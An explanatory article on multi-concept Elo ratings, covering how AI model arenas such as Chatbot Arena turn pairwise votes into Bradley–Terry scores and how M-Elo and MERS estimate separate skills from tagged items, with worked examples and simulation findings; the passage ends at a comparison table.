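# Multi-concept Elo ratings for AI models: estimating separate skills from pairwise comparisons

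## How does an arena turn votes into one score?

Multi-concept Elo is a statistical method for estimating several abilities of one contestant from a single stream of results. It extends the Elo system used in chess, which gives each player one rating. Researchers in educational testing developed it to follow students through practice questions. Each question is labeled with the skills it needs, and the student has a separate rating for each skill, which rises or falls with every answer.

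Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have mostly been rated with a single score. People compare two models' answers to the same question, a website collects the comparisons, and a formula turns them into a ranking. Separate ratings for mathematics, writing and other skills might reveal differences that the single score doesn't show, depending partly on how that score is calculated.

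### A vote between two anonymous models

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that was later called LMArena. In lower case, an arena is any platform that ranks models in this way. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any question or request, without suggestions from the site, and two models answer side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers with a button for "both are bad". The site reveals which models they were only after the visitor votes, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only judgements made before the models are revealed count towards the ranking. Each such judgement is a vote, and the question or request behind it is an item,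 or prompt.

Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they thought it too hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports them with 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of those votes on average, and its share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters were getting harder to please, but their comparisons stayed stable in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

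Other groups have since copied the format for narrower tasks. Copilot Arena uses it for code completion, and SciArena uses it for questions about the scientific literature. *DSArena* (2026), which lists both among its predecessors, applies it to data-science reports.

### The Elo update

Arena began with the chess method. Every model has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If A has rating a and B has rating b, the expected score of A is

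E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

After the vote, A's new rating is

a + K × (y − E)

where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how far one result can push a rating. The Elo update, then, moves ratings after each result in proportion to how surprising the result was.

If A is rated 1200 and B is rated 1100, with K = 32, the formula gives A an expected score of 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points. If B wins, A loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and falls to 1179.5, while B rises to 1120.5. The upset moves the ratings nearly twice as far as a win by A. A tie lowers A's rating by about 4.5 points, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is less than A's expected score.

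### Fitting all the votes at once

The update looks at one vote, adjusts two ratings and moves on. The alternative is to keep every vote and ask which set of strengths best accounts for all of them together. That is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths. With α for the strength of A and β for that of B, the chance that A wins is

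p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β))

Rearranging this gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β. The gap in strength therefore equals the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

An arena estimates the strengths with ordinary logistic regression, the standard tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote becomes a row in a table that has one column per model. The row holds +1 under the first model, −1 under the second and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome is 1 if the first model won. The regression finds the coefficients, one per model, that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, and these coefficients are the strengths. In the plain version, each model's predicted number of wins under the fitted strengths equals its actual number. The method is closely related to Elo, which uses the surprise y − E in a single vote to update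 the ratings, while the regression adjusts the strengths until the surprises cancel out for every model.

Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so only the differences between strengths matter. Leaderboards therefore choose a convenient zero and a familiar unit. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) uses a common convention, 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × strength. On this scale, one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

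| Lead in Elo points | Log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 150 | 0.86 | 70% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

A model rated 50 points above another still loses to it in about three votes out of seven, so a lead that looks large on a leaderboard can be modest in practice.

### Why arenas changed method

A drawback of the Elo update is that the scores depend on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, with K = 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B then gains about 17.5 points for its win, because it was rated lower, and finishes about 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. The Bradley–Terry fit rates the two models equally in both cases.

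Three points would hardly matter, but the effect persists however many votes come in, because the latest ones always weigh most. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that the online score never converges. Online updating suits chess because players improve and decline, and because a federation can update ratings without going back through every game. Neither reason applies well to an arena. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced the change, notes that the site has the complete history of votes and that most models don't change after release.

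LMSYS first used Elo. A large K let new models climb quickly but made the ratings unstable, while a small K kept the ratings stable but slowed new models' climb. The team then shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and ran the update on each, which steadied the ratings but left the margins of error too wide. Switching to Bradley–Terry produced very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings, but it improved the margins of error, making them appropriately wider for models with few votes and narrower for the rest.

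The new method requires each model to stay the same over time, so LMSYS began rating two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately. The older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. LMSYS was unsure whether the newer version was worse or whether the visitors and their prompts had changed.

Although the method has changed, people still say "Elo" when they mean a Bradley–Terry strength on the Elo scale. An earlier LMArena FAQ still told voters that each choice updated the scores by the Elo system. Below, "overall score" means the single Bradley–Terry rating from all votes together.

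### What a tie counts for

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. In the regression, one tied vote becomes two rows of weight ½, each recording a win for a different model. Kargi and Salinas note that this is the same as entering an outcome of 0.5. A tie pulls the two models' estimated strengths closer together.

That treats a tie as evidence that two models are about equally good, which is a doubtful assumption. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. They ran four rating systems through the votes in order, predicting each result before updating, then repeated the run without updating on draws. Predictions improved by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. Leaving out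 the same number of votes at random did not improve them.

Tang and colleagues studied what produces draws by having a language model grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. The gains in prediction are small and come from systems that update after each vote, so they are only weak evidence against Arena's regression. But the results do suggest that a fair part of what a vote records is about the prompt.

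### Two kinds of data

Multi-concept Elo was developed for learning programs, where a student answers an item and an answer key marks the reply right or wrong. The item is treated as the student's opponent. Its difficulty is on the same scale as the student's ability, and the gap between them gives the chance of a right answer. A benchmark with an answer key, such as a set of mathematics problems, provides the same kind of data about AI models. In an arena vote, two models answer the same item and a person decides which did better, and there may be no right answer.

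The Bradley–Terry model can be derived from a model of right and wrong answers to test items. Suppose A and B have strengths α and β and independently answer an item of difficulty d, with odds of being right of e^(α − d) for A and e^(β − d) for B. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is A are e^(α − d) / e^(β − d) = e^(α − β). The difficulty cancels, so the odds depend only on the difference in strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

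Because question difficulty cancels, an arena can let visitors ask anything without estimating how hard the questions are. But a question that both models get right and one that both get wrong produce the same tie, so the ratings don't show whether either model is good in absolute terms. This explains how harsher verdicts could leave the ranking unchanged, as Chen and colleagues found. A second limitation matters more for separate skills. Difficulty cancels only if d is the same for both models, but a geometry problem is easier for a model that is good at mathematics than for one that is not.

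### What one number leaves out

In an arena with two models, A and B, and two kinds of prompt, A might lead B by 150 points on mathematics and trail by 150 on writing. A would then win about 70% of the mathematics votes and 30% of the writing votes. If half the votes are on mathematics and half on writing, A wins exactly half of all votes, and the overall gap between the models' scores is zero.

If mathematics makes up 70% of the votes instead, A wins 0.7 × 0.703 + 0.3 × 0.297 = 58.1% of them, which is a log-odds of 0.328, or a lead of about 57 points. Averaging the two gaps directly would give 60 points, but the fit averages wins, which makes the lead slightly smaller. With the same two models, A leads by about 117 points when mathematics makes up 90% of the votes, and B leads by about 57 when it makes up 30%.

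A gap of zero is perhaps the most misleading, because two models with identical abilities would have the same gap as this pair of opposite specialists. For the specialists, it implies a 50% chance of winning on every prompt, which is always off by 20 percentage points.

Arena corrects for differences in how often it shows each pair of models. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability with which the site drew that pair, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the fit. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), promises unbiased scores however the site sets those probabilities. The weighting does not correct for the imbalance in what visitors choose to ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a released sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about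 Chaucer.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. In March 2026 Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it began to count the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the new prompts as longer, harder and more likely to involve coding and instruction-following. The new votes contain no ties, because Arena discards cases where the visitor skips the choice. Arena added terms to the regression for two biases in these votes, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, but it added no term for the change in subject matter. It warned only of slight shifts in the scores.

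A changing mix of prompts can reorder a leaderboard, as Singh and colleagues showed by simulating four models and two tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The first thousand votes came mostly from the first task, and the next thousand shifted towards the second. Retiring D at the halfway point, as regularly happens to older models on Arena, gave a completely different ranking from keeping all four models throughout. Singh and colleagues chose win rates that were far apart, so the simulation doesn't show how often such reordering happens in practice. In their analogy, Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. We can then guess how Tom would do against Ronald at chess, but not at tennis.

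To recover the two 150-point gaps from the votes, we also need to know which skill each vote tested. Arena has some of this information and publishes separate leaderboards for categories such as coding. Multi-concept Elo requires every item to be tagged with each skill it needs.

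## How does multi-concept Elo rate several skills from one answer?

Tags of this kind come from learning programs, which choose each student's next exercise from a bank of thousands. To do this, a program needs a running estimate of the student's ability, and Elo produces one by treating each answer as a match between the student and the exercise. *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* (Bolsinova, Brinkhuis and colleagues, 2022) counts a right answer as a win for the student and a wrong one as a win for the exercise, so a single answer updates both the student's ability and the exercise's difficulty.

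With one ability s and one difficulty d, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

p = σ(s − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Psychometricians call this the Rasch model. Ratings here are in log-odds, and the Elo update is the same as between two models, except that y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

More elaborate statistical models of students existed before anyone tried Elo. According to *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (Abdi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2019), these models generally need a large sample of answers before they can be used, and recalibration as new students and items arrive. By contrast, an Elo update takes one line of arithmetic and can be made from the first answer.

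### From one skill per item to several

In 2015 Doebler, Alavash and Giessing gave each person a separate rating for each skill, although every item still tested only one skill. As Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, an answer also changes the person's ratings for skills the item did not test, by a smaller amount that depends on how closely the skills are correlated. A wrong answer in algebra would then slightly lower a student's geometry rating too, if people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

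Many exercises need more than one skill. Abdi and colleagues give the example of a programming question that needs both lists and loops. If a student gets it wrong, a system that allows only one tag per item has to attribute the whole failure to either lists or loops.

Two groups published solutions in 2019. Abdi and colleagues called theirs M-Elo. Park, Cornillie and colleagues introduced the multidimensional Elo rating system (MERS) in *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth*. The name "MELO" is ambiguous because some later papers use it for M-Elo, while Zhang and colleagues use it for their own method, which is closer to MERS.

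### The tag matrix

Both methods start from a table with one row per item and one column per skill. This is the tag matrix, or Q-matrix in psychometrics. In its simplest form it holds a 1 where the item needs the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. M-Elo divides each row by its number of tags, so that the weights of an item always add up to 1:

| Item | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
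| Solve a quadratic equation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix a broken sorting function | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Write a program that estimates π | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Explain a proof and its code to a beginner | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The equal split is a convention, usually adopted because nobody knows how much each skill matters. Kandemir, Vie and colleagues (2024) kept it for that reason in *Adaptation of the Multi-Concept Multivariate Elo Rating System*, which applied M-Elo to a French question bank for medical students, with 31 medical specialties as the skills.

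The skills can have unequal weights if someone judges how strongly each question tests each skill. For *Shadowspect*, a geometry puzzle game, a mathematics teacher marked each puzzle as giving strong, weak or no evidence of each of four school standards. *The Affordances of Multivariate Elo-based Learner Modeling in Game-based Assessment* (Ruipérez-Valiente, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the strong standard a weight of ½ and divided the other ½ equally among the weak ones, so a puzzle with one strong and two weak standards had weights of ½, ¼ and ¼.

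M-Elo and MERS both reduce to the ordinary Elo update on an item with a single tag, so they can differ only on items with more than one. The share of such items varies a lot. In a university database course where Abdi and colleagues tried M-Elo, 144 of 1,632 items had more than one tag. In one of their algebra datasets, about a third did. The medical questions averaged 1.58 specialties each.

### Predicting the answer

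Suppose a student has a rating of 1.0 in mathematics and −0.2 in coding, and meets an item that needs both equally and has a difficulty of 0.2. M-Elo first takes the weighted average of the ratings on the tagged skills:

½ × 1.0 + ½ × (−0.2) = 0.4

It then treats this average as the student's ability on the item:

p = σ(0.4 − 0.2) = σ(0.2) = 0.55

In general, if each skill k has a rating s_k and a weight w_k, the predicted chance is p = σ(Σ w_k s_k − d). Skills without a tag have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the prediction.

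The model is compensatory, so strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another on the same item. A student with 0.4 in both skills also has a chance of 0.55, and so does one with 3.0 in mathematics and −2.2 in coding. The last case is hard to believe if the item requires working code. Park and colleagues also give a conjunctive model for items that need every skill at once, and under that model the first student's chance would be only 0.28.

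Multiple-choice items need a correction for lucky guesses. With four options, Abdi and colleagues would replace p with ¼ + ¾ × p, which raises the student's chance of a correct answer from 0.55 to 0.66. Some of the medical questions had several right options, and a guesser had to tick exactly the right set. Five options give 31 possible non-empty sets, so Kandemir and colleagues put the chance of guessing correctly at 1 in 31. The example below ignores guessing.

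### How M-Elo updates the ratings

The student gets the item wrong. The step size K is 0.4, or about 69 Elo points, roughly twice the K of 32 in the chess example.

For the item, M-Elo uses the error in the prediction just made:

new d = d + K × (p − y) = 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.42

For the skills, it makes a new prediction for each one, as if that skill alone had faced the item:

- mathematics: σ(1.0 − 0.2) = 0.69
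- coding: σ(−0.2 − 0.2) = 0.40

Each skill then moves in proportion to its own error. On mathematics alone the student had a 69% chance, so the wrong answer was a considerable surprise. On coding alone the chance was 40%, and a wrong answer was the likelier result. Writing p_k for the prediction from skill k, the update is

new s_k = s_k + c × K × w_k × (y − p_k)

The factor c keeps the exchange zero-sum, so that the skills together lose exactly what the item gains. It is the size of the error on the whole item divided by the weighted sum of the separate errors:

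c = |y − p| / Σ w_k |y − p_k| = 0.550 / (½ × 0.690 + ½ × 0.401) = 1.008

The mathematics rating therefore falls by 1.008 × 0.4 × ½ × 0.690 = 0.139, and the coding rating by 1.008 × 0.4 × ½ × 0.401 = 0.081. Together they lose 0.220, which equals the item's gain.

The formulas printed in Abdi and colleagues' original paper give different numbers from those here because they contain two errors. First, the skill update omits the tag weight. Without it, mathematics would fall by 0.278 and coding by 0.162, together twice what the item gains. The normalising factor makes the changes sum to zero only if each skill's update is also multiplied by its tag weight, as it is here. Second, the weight in the normalising factor multiplies only the prediction, when it should multiply the whole error. This makes no difference after a wrong answer, when y is 0, but after a right answer the changes no longer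 sum to zero.

The factor seems to matter little in practice. Kandemir and colleagues left it out. *Evaluating multidimensional extensions of the Elo rating systems for tracking ability* (Vermeiren, Hofman and Bolsinova, 2025) reports similar results from M-Elo simulations with and without it. The tag weight has a larger effect, because leaving it out doubles the step on items with two tags and triples it on items with three.

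### How far one answer should move a rating

The example uses a constant K of 0.4, a value that Park and colleagues trace to earlier work on educational data. Most applications let the step shrink as answers accumulate, since the tenth answer says more about a student than the thousandth. Abdi and colleagues use

K = γ / (1 + β × n)

where n counts the earlier updates, γ sets the first step and β sets how fast the steps shrink. They chose γ = 1.8 and β = 0.05, so the first answer has a step of 1.8, the step halves after 20 updates, and it reaches 0.4 after 70. On the medical platform, Kandemir and colleagues chose γ = 1 and β = 0.5, which brings the step down to 0.4 after only three. Both groups found that the exact values hardly affected their results.

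A student and an item usually have different histories, and when their step sizes differ, their rating changes no longer sum exactly to zero. The zero-sum rule is better thought of as a way to keep the updates in proportion than as an exact constraint.

Students also learn, and if the step kept shrinking towards zero, their ratings would eventually stop keeping up. Kandemir and colleagues therefore never let the step for a student fall below 0.03, a floor that takes effect after 65 attempts. They started returning students at the previous year's estimates and set n to 50, so that new answers could correct the old ratings without quickly overturning them. Abdi and colleagues saw a related problem in their database course. Elo treats students and items alike, although students improve over a term and the difficulty of the items stays the same.

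A language model doesn't change between benchmark questions, so its ratings don't need to track changes in skill. Evaluators can keep shrinking the update step as answers come in, or skip the updates and fit the ratings to all the answers at once, as arenas do with votes.

### How MERS updates the ratings

MERS makes no separate predictions for the skills. It has one prediction for the item, and every tagged skill moves by the same error:

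new s_k = s_k + K × w_k × (y − p)

In the example, each skill falls by 0.4 × ½ × 0.55 = 0.110. The item's difficulty rises to 0.42, as it did under M-Elo. The table also shows the results for a correct answer.

| | Before | Wrong, M-Elo | Wrong, MERS | Right, M-Elo | Right, MERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.000 | 0.861 | 0.890 | 1.061 | 1.090 |
| Coding | −0.200 | −0.281 | −0.310 | −0.081 | −0.110 |
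| Gap between the skills | 1.200 | 1.142 | 1.200 | 1.143 | 1.200 |
| Item difficulty | 0.200 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

After the wrong answer, both methods give the student a 0.47 chance of answering the same item correctly. The overall loss is the same, and the methods differ only in how they divide it between mathematics and coding.

Park and colleagues add the ratings of the tagged skills, while Abdi and colleagues average them. Vermeiren and colleagues point out that this difference is only a change of units. If we halve the student's ratings to 0.5 and −0.1, their sum is 0.4, the same as the earlier average, and the predicted chance is again 0.55. Both methods assume the same compensatory model but differ in how they update the ratings.

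A K from one paper can't be copied into the other unadjusted. With a weight of 1 for each skill, a K of 0.4 would lower the halved ratings by 0.22 each, which is 0.44 on the original scale and four times the change in the table. Also, converting the ratings keeps the predictions exactly the same only if every item has the same number of tags, as in the simulations by Vermeiren and colleagues. On an item that needs only mathematics, averaging uses the full rating of 1.0, while adding uses the halved rating of 0.5, so the predictions differ.

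Park and colleagues also let an answer change the ratings of skills that the item doesn't need, by a fraction D of the full step. The example sets D to zero. Zhang and colleagues consider the original choice of D largely arbitrary. They searched for good values and found 0.21 for a bank in which every item needs one skill and 0.48 for a bank in which most need two. But they mainly wanted to estimate item difficulty, and their errors in estimating ability grew as D rose.

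The compensatory model can also be updated in other ways. Bolsinova and colleagues keep an urn of green and red balls for each of a learner's skills and one for each item, where more green balls mean a higher rating. A right answer adds green balls to the learner's urns for the skills involved, and a wrong answer adds red ones. The program then draws balls from the learner's urns and the item's urn until it finds a combination that could have decided the match, and removes those balls. Unlike Elo, this method gives each rating a known margin of error.

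### Where the information about each skill comes from

If a model wrongly answers an item that needs both mathematics and coding, we can't tell from that answer alone which skill was at fault, and neither update identifies it. We can still estimate the skills separately because different items need different combinations of them.

Suppose a student starts at zero in both skills, every item has a fixed difficulty of zero, and K is 0.4. The student solves a mathematics item, which raises mathematics to 0.20, and then fails an item that needs both skills. MERS lowers both ratings by about 0.105, leaving mathematics at 0.095 and coding at −0.105. After the same two results again, mathematics is at 0.18 and coding at −0.21. The coding rating keeps falling, even though the student has not answered any items on coding alone, because there are no coding successes to offset the losses on shared items.

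If every item needed both skills, the two ratings could never differ. Both would start at zero and move by equal amounts after each answer, so a student who was excellent at mathematics and very bad at coding would appear average at both.

### Why M-Elo pulls skills together

In the table, the gap between mathematics and coding shrinks under M-Elo after both wrong and right answers. The skill with the higher rating always has the higher separate prediction, so a wrong answer is further from that prediction and lowers the rating more, while a right answer is closer to it and raises the rating less. With equal tag weights, every item that needs both skills therefore brings their ratings closer, whether the student gets it right or wrong.

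When a student rated 1.0 in mathematics and −0.2 in coding fails a programming problem in statistics, M-Elo lowers the mathematics rating more than the coding rating. This is because it compares the result with what the mathematics rating alone would have predicted, which ignores the student's known weakness in coding. One could reasonably object that the weaker skill, coding, is the more likely cause of the failure.

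MERS has a better justification for its equal split. Park and colleagues note that ordinary Elo is a form of stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a model by taking a small step after each observation in the direction that makes the observation more probable. With several skills, raising s_k by a small amount raises the weighted average by w_k times as much, so the slope of the log-probability of the answer with respect to s_k is w_k × (y − p). The MERS update is this slope multiplied by the step size. The M-Elo update uses y − p_k instead, which is the slope for a model in which the answer depends only on skill k.

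M-Elo would move ratings away from a student's true abilities even if they started out correct. Suppose the ratings match true abilities of 1.0 in mathematics and −0.2 in coding, so that the chance of a right answer really is 0.55. Under MERS, the mathematics rating rises by 0.090 with probability 0.55 and falls by 0.110 with probability 0.45, so its average change is zero. Under M-Elo, it rises by 0.061 or falls by 0.139 with the same probabilities, so mathematics loses an average of 0.029 per answer and coding gains the same amount.

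Items that need only one skill partly counteract this pull toward the average. Suppose a third of the items in a bank need only mathematics, a third need only coding and a third need both, all with a known difficulty of 0.2. With small steps and c left out, the ratings settle at about 0.79 for mathematics and 0.00 for coding. M-Elo would show a gap of 0.79 where the true one is 1.2, however many items the student answered. Without the tag weight, as in the version that Kandemir and colleagues used, the pull is stronger, and the same calculation gives about 0.69 and 0.10. MERS would settle around the true values. In their simulations, Vermeiren and colleagues found that M-Elo ratings were too close to the average, as expected from this argument.

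Two skills can get similar ratings even without M-Elo's update if the same items are tagged with both. In the geometry game, the estimates for three of the four standards had correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 with one another. Ruipérez-Valiente and colleagues built on M-Elo, but their printed formula gives every tagged skill the same error multiplied by its weight, so it works like MERS in this respect. The high correlations came from the tags. All 22 puzzles that the teacher coded carried all three standards, and 14 of them gave the three equal weights, so their ratings moved together. The fourth standard appeared on only three puzzles, and its correlations with the others were about 0.14. The researchers blame the order of their work, since they designed the puzzles first and looked for the standards in them afterwards.

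## Do multi-concept ratings recover the true skills?

Researchers can't directly observe a student's true skill in algebra, or a language model's in coding, so when they work with real answers, they judge a rating method by how well it predicts answers it has not yet seen. But a method can predict well and still get the skills wrong. To check the ratings themselves, researchers have to simulate answers from invented students with known skills and compare the resulting ratings with those skills.

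### When separate ratings start to pay

Abdi and colleagues first tested M-Elo on 70,000 simulated answers from 100 students to 1,000 items, each tagged with one to three skills. Each student's skills varied around a general level, and the researchers controlled how widely. The chance of a right answer depended on the student's average across the item's tagged skills, as M-Elo assumes. They trained M-Elo and ordinary Elo, which has one rating per student, on 70% of the answers and tested their predictions on the rest.

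The main measure was the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the method gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Ordinary Elo predicted better when each student was about equally good at everything, but M-Elo predicted better once each student's skills differed enough. With 100 skills instead of 10, the differences had to be larger before M-Elo predicted better.

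The amount of data per rating explains the delay. Each student had about 490 answers in the training set, and ordinary Elo used all of them for one rating. With about two tags per item, M-Elo had roughly 98 answers per skill when there were 10 skills, but only about 10 per skill when there were 100. A single rating misses the differences between skills but has little random error, so it is more accurate when those differences are small.

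Abdi and colleagues knew the true skills of their simulated students but published only the accuracy of the predictions, so we can't tell from their results how close M-Elo's ratings came to those skills.

### Small gains on real answers

The same team then used three sets of answers from Cognitive Tutor, a program that teaches algebra and records each step of a solution as a separate item.

| Course | Students | Skills | Items with several tags | AUC, ordinary Elo | AUC, M-Elo |
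|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I, 2005–06 | 575 | 112 | 35% | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| Algebra I, 2006–07 | 1,840 | 714 | 7% | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| Bridge to Algebra, 2006–07 | 1,146 | 493 | 8% | 0.676 | 0.712 |

M-Elo did slightly better each time. The share of answers it predicted correctly rose by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in the second course, where the AUC rose least, so the choice of measure affects which result looks impressive. Pelánek (2015), in *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models*, advises researchers to use the AUC more critically. One reason for caution is that the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method can score well even if its predicted probabilities are all far too high.

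In the last two courses, more than 90% of the items had a single tag. For these items, M-Elo is the same as keeping a separate Elo rating for each skill. Most of the gain in those courses probably came from having separate ratings, rather than from how M-Elo divides an answer among several tags.

Abdi and colleagues suggest that a student's ability does vary from skill to skill, but often not by much. A lack of data could also have limited M-Elo's performance. Students in the second course averaged just under 1,000 answers each, and the course had 714 skills.

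*Student Models for Prior Knowledge Estimation*, by Nižnan, Pelánek and Řihák, found a similarly small gain using 1.8 million answers from 43,000 people practising the names and locations of places. One of its models kept a general rating and corrected it for each group of places, such as the countries of one continent. The AUC rose from 0.748 with ordinary Elo to 0.755, and for 95% of the answers the two predictions were within 10 percentage points of each other. The researchers concluded that the extra ratings were useful mainly for the information they gave about students, but real answers can't establish whether that information is correct.

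### The medical students

Kandemir and colleagues tested M-Elo on a much larger scale. They used six months of practice data from 8,616 sixth-year French medical students, who gave 26.8 million answers to 357,317 questions in 31 specialties. Because the question bank was so large, most questions had few answers. The team dropped every question with fewer than 100 answers, which removed 79% of the questions but only 17% of the answers. They had already excluded the roughly 30% of the bank that had no specialty tag.

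At the end of the six months, the students sat a mock exam of 372 new questions. M-Elo had no difficulty ratings for these, so the team gave it the exam answers of 60% of the students and used it to predict those of the other 40%. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates all the abilities and difficulties together instead of updating them after each answer.

| Method | AUC | Answers predicted correctly |
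|---|---|---|
| M-Elo, all ratings starting at zero | 0.812 | 73.7% |
| M-Elo, starting from the previous year's estimates | 0.813 | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.811 | 73.6% |

The update therefore predicted as well as the full regression, with less computation. Starting from the previous year's estimates raised the AUC by 0.016 over the first 30 days of practice, but by only 0.002 over the last 30, when the new answers outweighed the old ones.

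All three methods used the specialty tags. Like M-Elo, the regression had a separate ability for each student in each specialty. The team did not run a version with one rating per student, so an AUC of 0.81 is not evidence that the tags helped. Much of that score may come from the difficulty ratings. About 5,000 students had already shown which exam questions were hard, and that is enough to predict fairly well which answers will be right without knowing anything about the student.

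The two methods also produced similar ratings, with a correlation of 0.97 for question difficulty and 0.86 for ability. The ability correlation pools all students and specialties, so it could be high even if the methods disagreed about which specialties each student was strong in, as long as they agreed on which students were strong overall.

### Ratings against known skills

The individual ratings matter because people act on them. In the database course where Abdi and colleagues tried M-Elo, the program showed students a chart of their skills and recommended questions on their weakest ones. Of the 55 students who answered a survey, 62% said the chart increased their trust in the recommendations. If the chart had been wrong, students who followed the recommendations would have practised the wrong skills.

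Vermeiren and colleagues ran the most direct test of accuracy. They simulated 1,000 students with three skills each and 600 items that each needed two of those skills in equal parts. Each student played 1,000 games of three items, one chosen at random for each pair of skills. The students' true skills never changed. They varied the correlation between skills from 0, where the skills were unrelated, to 0.8, where most students were good or bad at all three. They ran MERS, M-Elo and ordinary Elo on this data, repeated everything 500 times, and compared the average ratings over the last 400 games with the true skills.

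MERS came close to the true skills at every correlation between the skills. It rated strong students slightly too high and weak students slightly too low, as ordinary Elo also does when there is only one skill. M-Elo's errors were much larger. Its ratings were too close to the average, and the error grew for students further from it. Ordinary Elo was even less accurate. Both M-Elo and ordinary Elo improved as the correlation rose.

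This kind of error would be harmless if the ratings still put the students in the right order. The MERS ratings did, and their correlation with the true skills was almost 1. Under M-Elo, that correlation never exceeded 0.96, and it passed 0.95 only when the skills had a correlation of 0.8 with each other.

MERS was accurate, but its ratings took much longer to settle than those of M-Elo and ordinary Elo. M-Elo predicted answers better than MERS for the first 45 to 50 games, or about 140 answers, and MERS predicted them better from then on. Vermeiren and colleagues suggest starting students on M-Elo and switching them to MERS later.

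MERS is slow because an answer to an item that needs both mathematics and coding depends on the sum of the two skills. Finding which skill is stronger requires comparing results across different pairs of skills. For this set of items, we calculate that an error in the gap between two skills shrinks a quarter as fast as an error in the student's general level. With the team's K of 0.2, an error in the general level halves in about 19 games, while an error in a gap takes about 75.

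Skills that few items need also take more answers to estimate. In Park and colleagues' own simulations of MERS, every item in one set needed the first skill, but only 35% needed the second and 25% the third. The average squared error of the first rating fell to about 0.2 within 20 answers, while the errors of the other two were still above that after 200. A squared error of 0.2 means that a typical rating is off by 0.45 in log-odds, or nearly 80 Elo points. A full statistical fit to the same answers gave almost the same ratings, with correlations of 0.967 to 0.990, so the step-by-step update lost little of the information in the answers.

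### Nearly the same predictions, very different profiles

In the simulation by Vermeiren and colleagues, the average squared error of the predictions over the last 800 games was 0.1489 for MERS, 0.1504 for M-Elo and 0.1516 for ordinary Elo. The margins of error were too small to change the order. But ordinary Elo's error was less than 2% higher than that of MERS, even though MERS recovered all three skills and ordinary Elo doesn't distinguish between them.

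Most of the squared error is luck, which no rating can remove. If a student has a true chance p of answering correctly and a method predicts q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If the true chance is 0.7, a perfect prediction has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a prediction of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.22. Being wrong by ten percentage points would matter a good deal to anyone choosing the next question, but it raises the expected error by only 0.01. If MERS had predicted perfectly, the gap of 0.0028 between it and ordinary Elo would mean that ordinary Elo's predictions were typically off by about five percentage points.

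The second reason is that the items mix the skills. Consider a student with true skills of 1.0 in mathematics, 0.4 in coding and −0.2 in writing, who keeps answering items that need two skills each and have a known difficulty of zero. With small steps, the ratings settle where the average update is zero. MERS settles at the true skills. For the other two methods, the same condition gives these results:

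| | Truth | M-Elo | Ordinary Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Coding | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Writing | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Chance on mathematics with coding | 67% | 62% | 60% |
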